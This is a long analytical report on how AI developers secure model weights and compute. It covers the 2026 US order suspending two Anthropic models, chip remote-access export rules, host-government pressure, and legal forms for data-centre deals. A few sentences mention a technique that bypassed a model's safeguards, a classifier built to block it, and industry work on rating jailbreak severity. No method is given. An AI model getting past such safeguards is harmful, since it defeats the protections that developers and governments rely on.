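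Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those among its own employees. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

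The cloud platforms probably could not have solved this for Anthropic. They know which business pays for an account but seldom know the nationality of each employee who uses it. A clause requiring them to collect that information would have helped only if they had collected it long before the letter arrived.

Amazon's role shows how exposed a developer is to a contractor that also competes with it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had taken its concerns to senior officials, but does not name the company. A confidentiality clause might discourage a contractor from reporting a dangerous flaw to the government, though a developer that cares about safety should not want it to have that effect.

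The technique's importance is disputed. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. It argued that applying this standard to every company would prevent almost all new model releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest because it lost the sales, but government testers later agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong, both before and after Anthropic changed them.

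Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, an unpublished notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreigner, for a product that nobody had previously needed a licence to export, was unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control agency, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

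According to Mayer Brown, Commerce's legal grounds were its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both grounds were hard to apply to a chatbot. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of software as outside export control if the customer received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought it had none. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

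The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let approved partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on 1 July and to Amazon, Google and Microsoft's platforms soon afterwards.

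Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant attempts to get around those safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. It has begun working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners to draft a shared standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards).

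No contract could have kept Fable 5 running, but a contract can settle in advance who bears the cost. For example, it can let a developer suspend a model on a government's order without breaching the agreement, and require hosting platforms to carry out a shutdown within hours. Mayer Brown noted that, on a broad reading of the letter, foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure might need licences even inside the United States. A compute provider could then have to move some of its technicians away from a developer's machines at short notice.

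### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The government took a more conventional route in November, when it published a regulation on chips. US law already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, and the law on this was unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap from 19 November.

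An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Data centres that operate as a single system count together, so a provider can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between them.

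The rule also applies after the sale. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 1,000 H100s for a local customer, loses that customer, and rents all of the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary. The bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator must obtain a licence for it, even though nothing has crossed a border. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that US companies' data centres abroad get no exemption.

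Exporters must ask foreign data centres for records of the checks they make on their own customers. If a data centre refuses, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

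US developers can still rent chips abroad for their own work, but their compute providers may ask more questions. Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the rule can cover a customer from an unrestricted country if the customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A developer renting in Europe might therefore have to tell its provider about its own customers. The developer also has a reason to ask about the provider's other tenants, since a provider that breaks the rule could lose its supply of chips. Lenders have similar reasons, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that finance foreign data centres to review their customers too.

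Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that the bureau did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The firm also doubts that the bureau has authority for the whole rule, because the bureau supported the unpassed bill on remote access and had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The rule is already in force, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

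Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A developer's choice of compute provider in Malaysia therefore depends partly on where the provider's parent company is based, even if the providers have the same physical security.

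The bureau also abolished a 2025 control on exporting model weights, which it had never enforced. That removes a specific restriction on US developers storing their weights abroad, although the June letter suggests that Commerce could impose one on a single company overnight. The new rule separately authorises is-informed letters about chips.

### What a host government can do

The country where a data centre is located has more physical control over it than the developer or the US government, because its police can enter the building and its courts can jail the staff. Under section 69 of India's Information Technology Act, officials can order a company to help decrypt data, and a person who refuses can face up to seven years in prison. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A technician who must choose between breaking the employer's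 contract and going to prison will probably break the contract.

Developers often ask contractors to warn them about government demands and to challenge those demands in court, but the law can limit these promises. The GDPR lets a processor depart from the controller's instructions if EU or national law requires it, and stay silent if the law forbids a warning. British law also bars companies from revealing certain surveillance orders. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new users in the UK, after press reports that the government had ordered it to provide access to users' files. Apple did not publicly confirm the order.

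Storing data in a friendly country does not always prevent other governments from obtaining it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that a US provider controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, to guarantee that French public data would never go to the US authorities without French approval. The director could not, but said no such transfer had ever happened. A developer should therefore consider the provider's home country as well as the data centre's location. A developer that holds its own encryption keys protects its stored files from such demands, but this protects model weights much less while they are in use.

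Some countries also require companies to keep certain data within their borders, a policy called localisation, which can determine who operates the machines. Foreign cloud companies can't freely run their own data centres in mainland China, so a Chinese company, Sinnet, owns and operates Amazon's Beijing region, and another, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's cloud services in the country. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to a state-backed company in Guizhou and began storing the encryption keys in China. A developer that negotiated guards and access rules with Amazon or Microsoft would need to check whether the Chinese operator had agreed to any of them.

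Host governments also have less visible leverage. Officials can delay the land, grid power, import clearance and work visas a data centre needs without touching the developer's contract. They can also demand information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A provider would have to answer the ministry even if the developer considered the number of chips it uses secret. If a government confiscated a server, arbitration in another country could eventually lead to an award of money but would not recover the server.

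A location can also become a military target. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). The attacks forced sites offline and caused outages in banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

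Guards and access logs don't protect against drones, and many contracts excuse a supplier that fails to perform because of war. A developer can ask for spare capacity in another region, far enough away that the same conflict is unlikely to affect both. This is harder if a localisation law keeps the data in the country. The developer should also agree with the supplier what happens to the disks after an attack, because firefighters, engineers and salvage crews may enter a damaged hall while the doors and cameras aren't working.

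### Agreements between governments

In the Gulf, the United States has tried to reinforce private contracts with promises from the host state. The best-known example began in April 2024, when Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close links to the UAE's rulers. The US government worried that American chips and models would pass through G42 to China, so Microsoft and G42 consulted the US and UAE governments and signed a security agreement, which they called an intergovernmental assurance agreement.

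G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and accepted rules on protecting Microsoft's technology and checking who uses it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. He said in a May 2024 interview that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on the UAE's courts. The companies have not published the full text of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how large the penalties are, who inspects the sites or what would count as a breach.

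This is mainly an agreement between two companies, despite its name. Its strength comes from the US government's control over chips. Microsoft needs export licences to equip its data centres in the UAE, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to them or refuse further licences. G42 could therefore lose far more than the penalties if it breaks its promises. The arrangement protects a developer such as OpenAI, whose models Microsoft hosts, only as far as Microsoft and the US government choose to enforce it.

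The two governments made a broader arrangement in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, and announced a campus for AI data centres with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology, and the US said that American companies would operate the data centres. G42 is building OpenAI's Stargate UAE project on the same campus. OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle are due to operate it, which should give OpenAI more control over staff and access than it would have as an ordinary tenant.

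The general promises, planned capacity and companies involved are public, but the detailed security requirements and any procedure for dealing with a breach are not. The two sides' main shared concern was that chips might reach China. A developer also has to worry that the host state itself might want a copy of its model weights, which the published terms do not address.

In July 2026 the UAE became the first Arab country in A:5, a US export category for trusted partners, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that the change prepared the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence. The change came four months after the drone strikes, so the risk of another attack did not stop the US government from encouraging more data centres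 there.

The November rule may have withdrawn part of that privilege. Holland & Knight reports that it requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. But the bureau's summary and several other law firms list only the five countries already mentioned. A developer planning to rent in Abu Dhabi would need to confirm with the bureau whether the rule covers the UAE, and to check that its provider, landlord and chip owner are all preapproved, because a single unapproved company could delay delivery.

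## Choosing a legal form

Within the limits governments set, a developer can choose its legal relationship with the companies that own or run its machines. It can own a company that does the work, share one with a partner, rent a building or chips, buy a service, or hire somebody to run what it owns. The parties can write specific security rules, such as one about visitor badges, into any of these deals. The legal form matters more when something happens that the rules don't cover, or when the other side breaks its promises or runs out of money.

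### Five ways to arrange the work

A wholly owned subsidiary is a separate company whose shares all belong to the developer. The developer appoints the directors, the directors appoint the managers, and the managers direct the staff. If the company's rules don't cover a question, the developer can settle it through the board. The developer can also dismiss a disobedient manager without first proving a breach of contract.

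In a joint venture, the developer and a partner own a company together. The company's managers direct the staff, although the partners often agree that one of them will run the site. Their agreement usually lists decisions that need both partners' consent. The board votes on everything else and can't act if it is evenly divided. Fluidstack has joint-venture partners at two of the sites that serve Anthropic.

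A lease gives the tenant the use of a building or a set of chips for a fixed period, while the owner keeps legal title. The tenant directs any technicians it brings. Many landlords supply guards and maintenance crews, as TeraWulf does at Lake Mariner, and continue to direct them. On matters the lease doesn't cover, the tenant usually decides how to use the space from day to day, and the owner has more say over structural changes and what happens after the lease ends.

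Under a services contract, the developer buys a result, such as a quantity of computing power or a batch of rated conversations. The provider chooses the workers, directs them and decides whatever the contract leaves out. CoreWeave sells capacity under such contracts. A developer that gives the provider's technicians daily orders may gain some practical control, but courts in some countries could treat the developer as their joint employer.

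An operating or management contract separates the owner from the operator, as in the hotel example. A developer could own a site and hire a manager, or manage a site that belongs to someone else, as Anthropic reportedly planned to do in June 2026. The operator directs the staff and normally has wide discretion over daily work. The owner keeps decisions about the asset, such as whether to sell or rebuild it.

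Real deals, such as the one at Lake Mariner, combine these forms. Companies can also add a government-backed assurance agreement, like the one between Microsoft and G42, to any of these forms, but the agreement doesn't in itself change who directs the technicians.

### Dependence after signing

A developer choosing a compute provider may have ten bidders. A year after signing, its engineers have adapted their software to the chosen provider's network, and the provider has built data halls to suit the developer's cooling design, so replacing the other would be expensive for either of them.

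Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for research on why companies make some things and buy others, explained in *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009) that a contest among many bidders can turn into a relationship between two parties that depend on each other. He considered this change central to the problem. It happens when the parties invest in specific assets, which lose value if their owners have to use them elsewhere. The dependence lasts through the contract and into the negotiations to renew it.

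Dependence does harm mainly because contracts are incomplete. People can't foresee or describe every event, so every complex contract has gaps. Most cause no trouble, because the parties treat the contract as a rough guide and sort out small problems between themselves. A gap becomes dangerous when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high enough to tempt one side to exploit the other. Two separate companies may then end up in court, whereas two departments of one company have a common boss who can settle the dispute, which is why Williamson calls the firm "its own final court of ultimate appeal".

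The theory predicts that companies will buy standard goods on the market and bring work in-house as relationship-specific assets and unexpected changes become more important. Long contracts with strong commitments are the intermediate option. Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 and cited reviews that found them broadly supportive. On this reasoning, a developer can safely buy ordinary image labelling from the cheapest competent firm, but should think harder about outsourcing a site designed around its own security system.

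Owning the supplier also has drawbacks. Suppose a developer buys its compute provider and promises to leave the managers alone unless security requires it to intervene. Williamson argues that neither side can rely on such a promise. The developer now controls the accounts and can move profits away from the managers, who then have less reason to look after the equipment. Their neglect may take a long time to show and be hard to prove. An outside specialist that could lose its customers after a break-in may therefore take more care than an in-house department with a guaranteed budget.

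### Residual control

Williamson's explanation leaves a puzzle, because managers who exploited gaps in the contract when their company was an independent supplier might behave just as selfishly as employees. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked what changes when one company buys the other. Their paper *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) answers by dividing rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner.

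They illustrate this with a publisher that hires a printer to produce a set number of books. The books sell well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't mention a second print run. The owner of the press then decides whether to print more. If the printer owns it, the printer can refuse until the publisher offers a good price, but if the publisher owns it, the publisher can go ahead.

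A data centre raises many questions that a contract may not cover. A developer's contract may require two guards at the door but not specify whether technicians can carry phones. If phones later turn out to be a risk, whoever has residual control over the site decides what to do. A developer without that control has to ask for a change and probably pay for it.

Grossman and Hart assume that ownership doesn't by itself reveal anything new, because a customer can negotiate the same audits of an independent supplier that a parent company could order at its subsidiary. They concede in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. This exception is important for security. An owner that operates its own site can look through last month's camera footage whenever it likes, while a customer can do so only if someone thought to include that right in the contract.

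Hart and the economist John Moore later extended the theory to many assets and workers. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) summarises their conclusions, including that assets that depend on one another should have the same owner, and that people who are essential to an asset should own it. A developer could apply the first conclusion by keeping control of both its weights and the encryption keys that protect them.

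Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny also used the theory to compare public and private prisons. Governments write detailed contracts about food, health care and education, but find it much harder to specify how guards should use force or how good the guards should be. A private company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract. A government that runs the prison can forbid this. Hart cites evidence that private prisons are more violent, but adds that their wardens have a stronger incentive to find better ways of working.

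Compute providers face a similar temptation. A contract can easily set the number of guards on each shift but can do little to keep them alert. The provider keeps the money it saves on wages, while the developer bears most of the loss if someone steals a model. Hart thinks competition strengthens the case for private suppliers, since customers can leave a bad one. That protection is weaker in data centres, where a customer may not discover poor security until after a theft.

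### A security upgrade that nobody foresaw

An example shows how residual control affects spending on security. Two years into a deal, a new kind of attack appears. Upgrading the locks and cameras around the servers would stop it, but the contract doesn't mention this upgrade. It would cost 10 and be worth 50 to the developer, for a net gain of 40.

A developer that owns and operates the site orders the upgrade and pays 10, for a net gain of 40. Under a services contract, the provider has to agree. If the two sides split the net gain evenly, the developer pays the provider 30, which covers the provider's cost of 10 and leaves each side with 20. The upgrade goes ahead in both cases, and the contract affects only how the gain is divided.

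The outcome changes if the developer has to prepare before it can use the upgrade. Suppose its engineers must spend months adapting their software, at a cost of 25, before negotiations begin. A developer that owns and operates the site spends 25 to gain 40, and finishes 15 ahead. A services customer would spend 25 to gain 20, and lose 5. It can't recover the 25 in the negotiations, because the money is already spent and the provider can still hold out for half of the 40. So the customer doesn't prepare, the upgrade never happens, and the provider misses a profit of 20.

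| Arrangement | Developer pays for the upgrade | Gain before preparation costs | Result after spending 25 to prepare | Does it prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns and operates the site | 10 | 40 | +15 | Yes |
| Services contract, gain split evenly | 30 | 20 | −5 | No |
| Joint venture in which each partner has a veto | 30 in all | 20 | −5 | No |
| Services contract with a price of cost plus 20% | 12 | 38 | +13 | Yes |

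The joint venture gives the same result as the ordinary services contract because the other partner can block the upgrade until it receives half of the gain. A casting vote on security would let the developer order the upgrade without the other partner's consent. If the venture paid for the upgrade, each would bear 5 of the cost, so the developer would gain 45 and the other partner would lose 5. A partner that expects this will resist giving up its veto unless the developer agrees to pay for whatever it orders.

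Under a services contract, the developer could obtain a right to order security changes at cost plus a fixed margin, as in the last row. This would give it most of the benefit of owning the site, though the two sides may still argue about whether a change counts as security and what it cost. The provider could also contribute between 5 and 20 towards the preparation, which would leave both better off, but this works only if they can describe the preparation in advance. It's easy to specify the purchase of new equipment, but much harder to specify how thoroughly the developer's engineers should learn the provider's systems.

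The even split also assumes that the developer can't go elsewhere. If it could move its work and still gain 30, the two sides would bargain over only the remaining 10, and the developer would gain 35 in total, enough to justify the preparation. Hart describes a power plant that fears dependence on one coal mine and builds halfway between several, despite higher transport costs. Anthropic's software for moving work between different companies' chips could give it similar protection, though Anthropic also has to secure more sites.

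Ownership can discourage the supplier from preparing. Suppose the developer has no preparation to do, but the site's engineers could find a way to make the upgrade free if they spent 4 in advance. This would raise the total gain from 40 to 50. An independent provider's half would rise from 20 to 25, so it would spend the 4. If the same engineers work for the developer, the developer keeps the saving, so the engineers have little reason to look for it unless the developer finds a way to reward them.

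### When the owner has less control than a tenant

The theory attaches residual control to ownership, which works best for machines and buildings, but much of a data centre's security depends on people. Hart recognises this limit, noting that buying a coal mine is worth little if nobody can replace its manager, because the manager could still demand a huge pay rise for carrying out an order.

Suppose the upgrade is a second technician at every repair instead of better locks. One developer owns its building but has hired an operator under a ten-year contract that doesn't mention working in pairs. If it can't realistically replace the operator, it must bargain, and an even split leaves it with 20. Another developer rents a similar building and employs its own technicians, so it can tell them to work in pairs, pay 10 and gain the full 40. The tenant has more control than the owner over how repairs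 are staffed, although the owner would have more control over changes to the building, such as moving a wall.

A developer that hires an operator should make the operator easy to replace. It can keep the administrator accounts and repair records in its own name, and secure the right to offer jobs to the operator's staff if the agreement ends. If the developer has to change operators quickly, these terms matter more than owning the building.

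Hart also became dissatisfied with the theory's foundations. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that fully rational companies could avoid the problem without anyone changing ownership. Their contract could require the supplier to state its costs, let the customer challenge the figure, and set fines that make honesty the best choice. Hart knew of no company that had done this. He concluded that people aren't fully rational, and he and Moore turned to a different approach. According to an article on VoxEU, nearly all of his recent work ignored residual control. The basic model also assumes that both sides have the same information, so it doesn't cover a provider that knows far more than its customer about its guards. It remains useful for finding out who would decide a question the contract omits, but it cannot predict what a real provider would charge.

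### Subsidiaries and local law

A subsidiary must obey the law of the country where it operates, and that country's courts decide who may act for it. The dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, shows how completely an owner can lose control of a subsidiary. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, which owns factories and sales companies in China.

In September 2025 the Dutch government barred Nexperia from making major changes for a year because it worried that the company's technology and production would move to China. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put the shares held by its owner, Wingtech, under independent management, as IO+ recounted in *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). The court's measures remained after the government suspended its order in November 2025, so Wingtech still owned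 Nexperia but could no longer run it.

Nexperia soon had the same problem with its own subsidiaries. Managers in China told employees they could ignore instructions from abroad, according to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. When headquarters dismissed John Chang, its head of global sales and marketing, the Chinese unit announced that the dismissal had no effect under Chinese company and labour law (Evertiq, *Nexperia China questions dismissal of sales executive*, 2025). It also said that contracts Chang signed there remained valid.

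In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), headquarters accused its Chinese companies of taking corporate seals, which Chinese businesses use to sign documents, and of telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts. It stopped direct shipments of silicon wafers to them after they refused to pay. This put pressure on the factory without a court's help, but by September 2026 the Chinese unit was approving domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). By then, a court in Dongguan had frozen Nexperia's shares in its Chinese companies until August 2029, and Nexperia acknowledged that it had no control over those companies.

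Nexperia has also sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese companies in a Dutch court. According to Wingtech, Nexperia alleges that the Chinese companies broke internal agreements (The Standard, *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*). Wingtech rejects the claims and accuses the Dutch court's managers of discriminating against Chinese investors and in effect expropriating its investment (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). A parent company that has to sue its subsidiaries for breach of contract is in much the same position as an ordinary customer.

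The Nexperia dispute was an extreme case because two governments were involved and the local managers could seek support from the Dutch company's Chinese owner. Managers of a developer's subsidiary in Norway are much less likely to rebel. But every subsidiary depends on local banks, courts and officials to recognise its managers. In a riskier country, a developer could keep the encryption keys and administrator accounts elsewhere and stop sending new models if it lost control, though it couldn't recover weights that local staff had already copied.

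### Aircraft leasing as a precedent

Aviation law separates the owner of an aircraft from its operator and gives the operator most of the responsibility for safety. An airline can rent an aircraft without a crew (a dry lease) or with one (a wet lease). In the US, the eCFR's *§ 110.2 Definitions* defines a wet lease as any arrangement that supplies a whole aircraft and at least one crew member. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1008/2008* (2008), a dry-leased aircraft flies under the customer's operating certificate and a wet-leased one under the supplier's.

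The company responsible for a flight is the one with operational control, meaning authority to start, conduct and end it. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), some aircraft owners try to avoid this responsibility through sham dry leases, in which the customer supposedly rents only the aircraft but the leasing company also services and flies it. The customer may then be legally responsible for a flight it doesn't run. The FAA's *Truth in Leasing* (2016) lists seven questions that help identify the real operator, whatever the lease is called. Five have close equivalents in a data centre.

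| What the FAA asks about an aircraft | What a developer could ask about a data centre |
|---|---|
| Who assigns the crew and aircraft, and starts or ends flights? | Who assigns technicians and machines, and can stop a training run? |
| Whom do the pilots work for? | Whom do the technicians and guards work for? |
| Who maintains the aircraft, and where? | Who repairs the servers, and do faulty disks leave the site? |
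| Who checks before departure that the crew and aircraft meet the rules? | Who checks the staff and machines before the weights arrive? |
| Who decides when maintenance happens, and who pays? | Who schedules repairs and software updates, and who pays? |

A bare-metal service resembles a dry lease, except that the provider's technicians look after the hardware. A managed service is closer to a wet lease. The FAA's approach suggests looking at what each side does, because a contract's name may not show that it mixes the two. The FAA also warns customers that responsibility for any item on its list gives them some operational control and could make them accountable for violations. A developer that demands more say over a site should expect more blame when something goes wrong there.

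Rewording the lease doesn't help if the practice stays the same. Jay Bird Air asked whether it could hire a manager for its aircraft, lease them out without crews, and encourage its customers to use the same manager for pilots and other services. The FAA (2011) replied that this might affect who had operational control, and that it would look at how the arrangement worked in practice. Similarly, a data-centre tenant that hires all its technicians from the landlord's preferred contractor may be less independent in practice than under the terms of its lease.

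US law also requires a lease of a large aircraft to end with a large-print clause naming the party responsible for operational control, and that party must sign it. The customer sends a copy to the FAA within 24 hours and keeps another in the aircraft. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FAA decides and records which party has operational control in an airline's wet lease. The FAA's *Wet Lease Policy Guidance* (2005) warned that some other deals could leave control with companies that had no certificate, which the rules don't allow.

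No comparable certificate exists for running a data centre that holds model weights, and the AI laws mostly bind the developer, not the operator. Developers can still borrow the clause by writing a compute contract that names one company as the operator of each layer of the site, from the doors to the host software, and requires that company to sign. This would be especially useful at a site with a landlord, a cloud company and a financing company, where each might otherwise assume another was in charge.

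### When the other side goes bankrupt

The choice of legal form also matters if the other party goes bankrupt, because that party may no longer be able to keep its promises. Under US law, a bankrupt company can reject a contract if both sides still have substantial duties under it. Rejection counts as a breach and doesn't terminate the agreement, as Troutman Pepper's *Creditor's Rights Toolkit* (2023) explains.

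In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology*, the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that a company rejecting a contract in bankruptcy cannot take back rights the contract has already granted (SCOTUSblog, *Mission Product Holdings Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC*, 2019). The case concerned a trademark licence, but Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a dealer that leases a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it every month. If the dealer goes bankrupt and rejects the lease, it can stop servicing the copier but can't take it back (Business Law Today, *Mission Accomplished*, 2019).

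Leased chips are a close parallel. A developer whose leasing company rejects the contract should be able to keep using the racks, though it may need to find someone else to repair them. The developer would have less protection against a lender with an earlier claim on the chips. Before signing, it can ask that lender to promise not to disturb the lease as long as the developer pays the rent.

A tenant can usually stay in a building after a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease. Whether the lease continues depends on what the tenant does, according to Lau (2016). In December 2024 a Massachusetts bankruptcy court held that a tenant could set its losses against the rent, but could not withhold rent until it had proved them (ABI's *§ 365(h)* summarises the ruling). A developer that wants to stay should therefore say so in writing and go on paying. It could still lose the space if the landlord sells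 the building, because some US courts have allowed sales that end a tenant's rights.

A developer that buys services has much weaker protection if the provider becomes insolvent, because the provider mainly owes it future computing power and can stop supplying it. The developer can claim damages, but it ranks with the other unsecured creditors and may recover only a fraction. It also needs to remove its data from machines that the provider's creditors now want to sell. Labelling firms can fail in the same way, as Sama's liquidation shows.

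If a joint-venture partner goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell its shares in the venture, perhaps to one of the developer's rivals. The developer can negotiate a right to buy the shares first, though a bankruptcy court may refuse to enforce a clause that takes effect only because a company has failed. If an operator goes bankrupt, a developer that owns the site keeps it but has to find new staff quickly. A developer that manages someone else's building is worse off if the owner goes bankrupt, because it may lose the contract that gives it access. A subsidiary can go bankrupt too, and a court may then put its own appointee in charge and pay the creditors before the parent. The developer can often prevent this by keeping the subsidiary solvent. Bankruptcy rules differ between countries, so a developer renting abroad needs to check which law would apply to its landlord and what it says.

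### Matching the form to the work

For routine labelling or spare computing capacity, a services contract is usually enough if the developer can leave quickly. For unreleased weights, a lease with the developer's own technicians offers much of the control of ownership and survives the landlord's bankruptcy better than a services contract. Its main drawback is having to recruit and manage those technicians at every site. Full ownership makes most sense where the developer expects to change its security often, can hire people it trusts, and is building in a country whose government is unlikely to intervene.

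In the table, the developer is the parent company, the partner, the tenant, the customer or the owner of the managed site.

| Legal form | Who gives orders to staff | Who decides what the documents leave open | If the other side goes bankrupt | Developer's strongest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Managers whom the developer's board appoints | Developer, within local law | Court appointee may replace the subsidiary's board | Replace the managers |
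| Joint venture | Venture's managers, or the partner that runs the site | Board vote; deadlock if evenly split | Partner's shares may go to a stranger | Veto, or buy out the partner |
| Lease of a site or chips | Developer, for its own staff; landlord, for any staff it supplies | Developer on daily use; owner on most other matters | Developer can usually stay or keep the chips, but may lose repairs and services | Keep possession and set proven losses against rent |
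| Services contract | Provider | Provider | Service can stop; developer claims money as a creditor | Leave and take the work elsewhere |
| Operating or management contract | Operator | Developer on the asset; operator on daily work | Developer keeps the site but needs a new operator | Dismiss the operator and take the site back |

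## Writing security terms into a compute contract

A services contract leaves the provider to decide whatever the text omits, so a developer has to settle its security requirements before it signs. Outsiders rarely see the signed terms, because US securities rules let a company keep an ordinary business contract out of its public filings unless its business depends heavily on the contract. In 2026 regulators asked SpaceX how it had decided whether to file its agreement with Anthropic, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

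CoreWeave has filed several such contracts, including a *Master Services Agreement* with Meta from December 2023, which covers several kinds of cloud service, and one with OpenAI from May 2025, which covers bare-metal machines. Both contain general terms under which the customer places separate orders. In March 2026 Meta ordered about $21 billion of capacity, running to 2032, under the 2023 terms, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). That order brought Meta's total to $35 billion (Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026)). OpenAI's orders total up to $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025), but one of CoreWeave's loan agreements refers to a separate OpenAI contract from March 2025, so the filed contract may cover only part of this total.

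CoreWeave withheld most of the amounts and many of the deadlines from the public copies. It also left out the exhibits, which include the security standards (Exhibit E for OpenAI, Exhibit A for Meta), so the public can't tell which specific controls it promised. A term missing from the main text may appear in an exhibit or order form.

The two contracts also rank their parts differently. The order form comes first in both, but OpenAI's exhibits override the main text (section 13(e)), whereas Meta's main text overrides its exhibits (section 15(c)). If a term in Meta's security exhibit conflicts with a weaker one in the main text, the weaker one applies.

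### Layers, standards and people

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave divides responsibility for each site. CoreWeave is responsible for the equipment and infrastructure it uses to provide the service (1(e)), and OpenAI for whatever it installs on top (1(f)). OpenAI must secure its own part, except where CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching the agreed security standards (4(b)). Each company leads investigations on its own side (4(c)). The main text doesn't mention the servers' management controllers. They probably fall on CoreWeave's side because they are part of the hardware, but a careful drafter would name them, along with the encryption keys and model weights.

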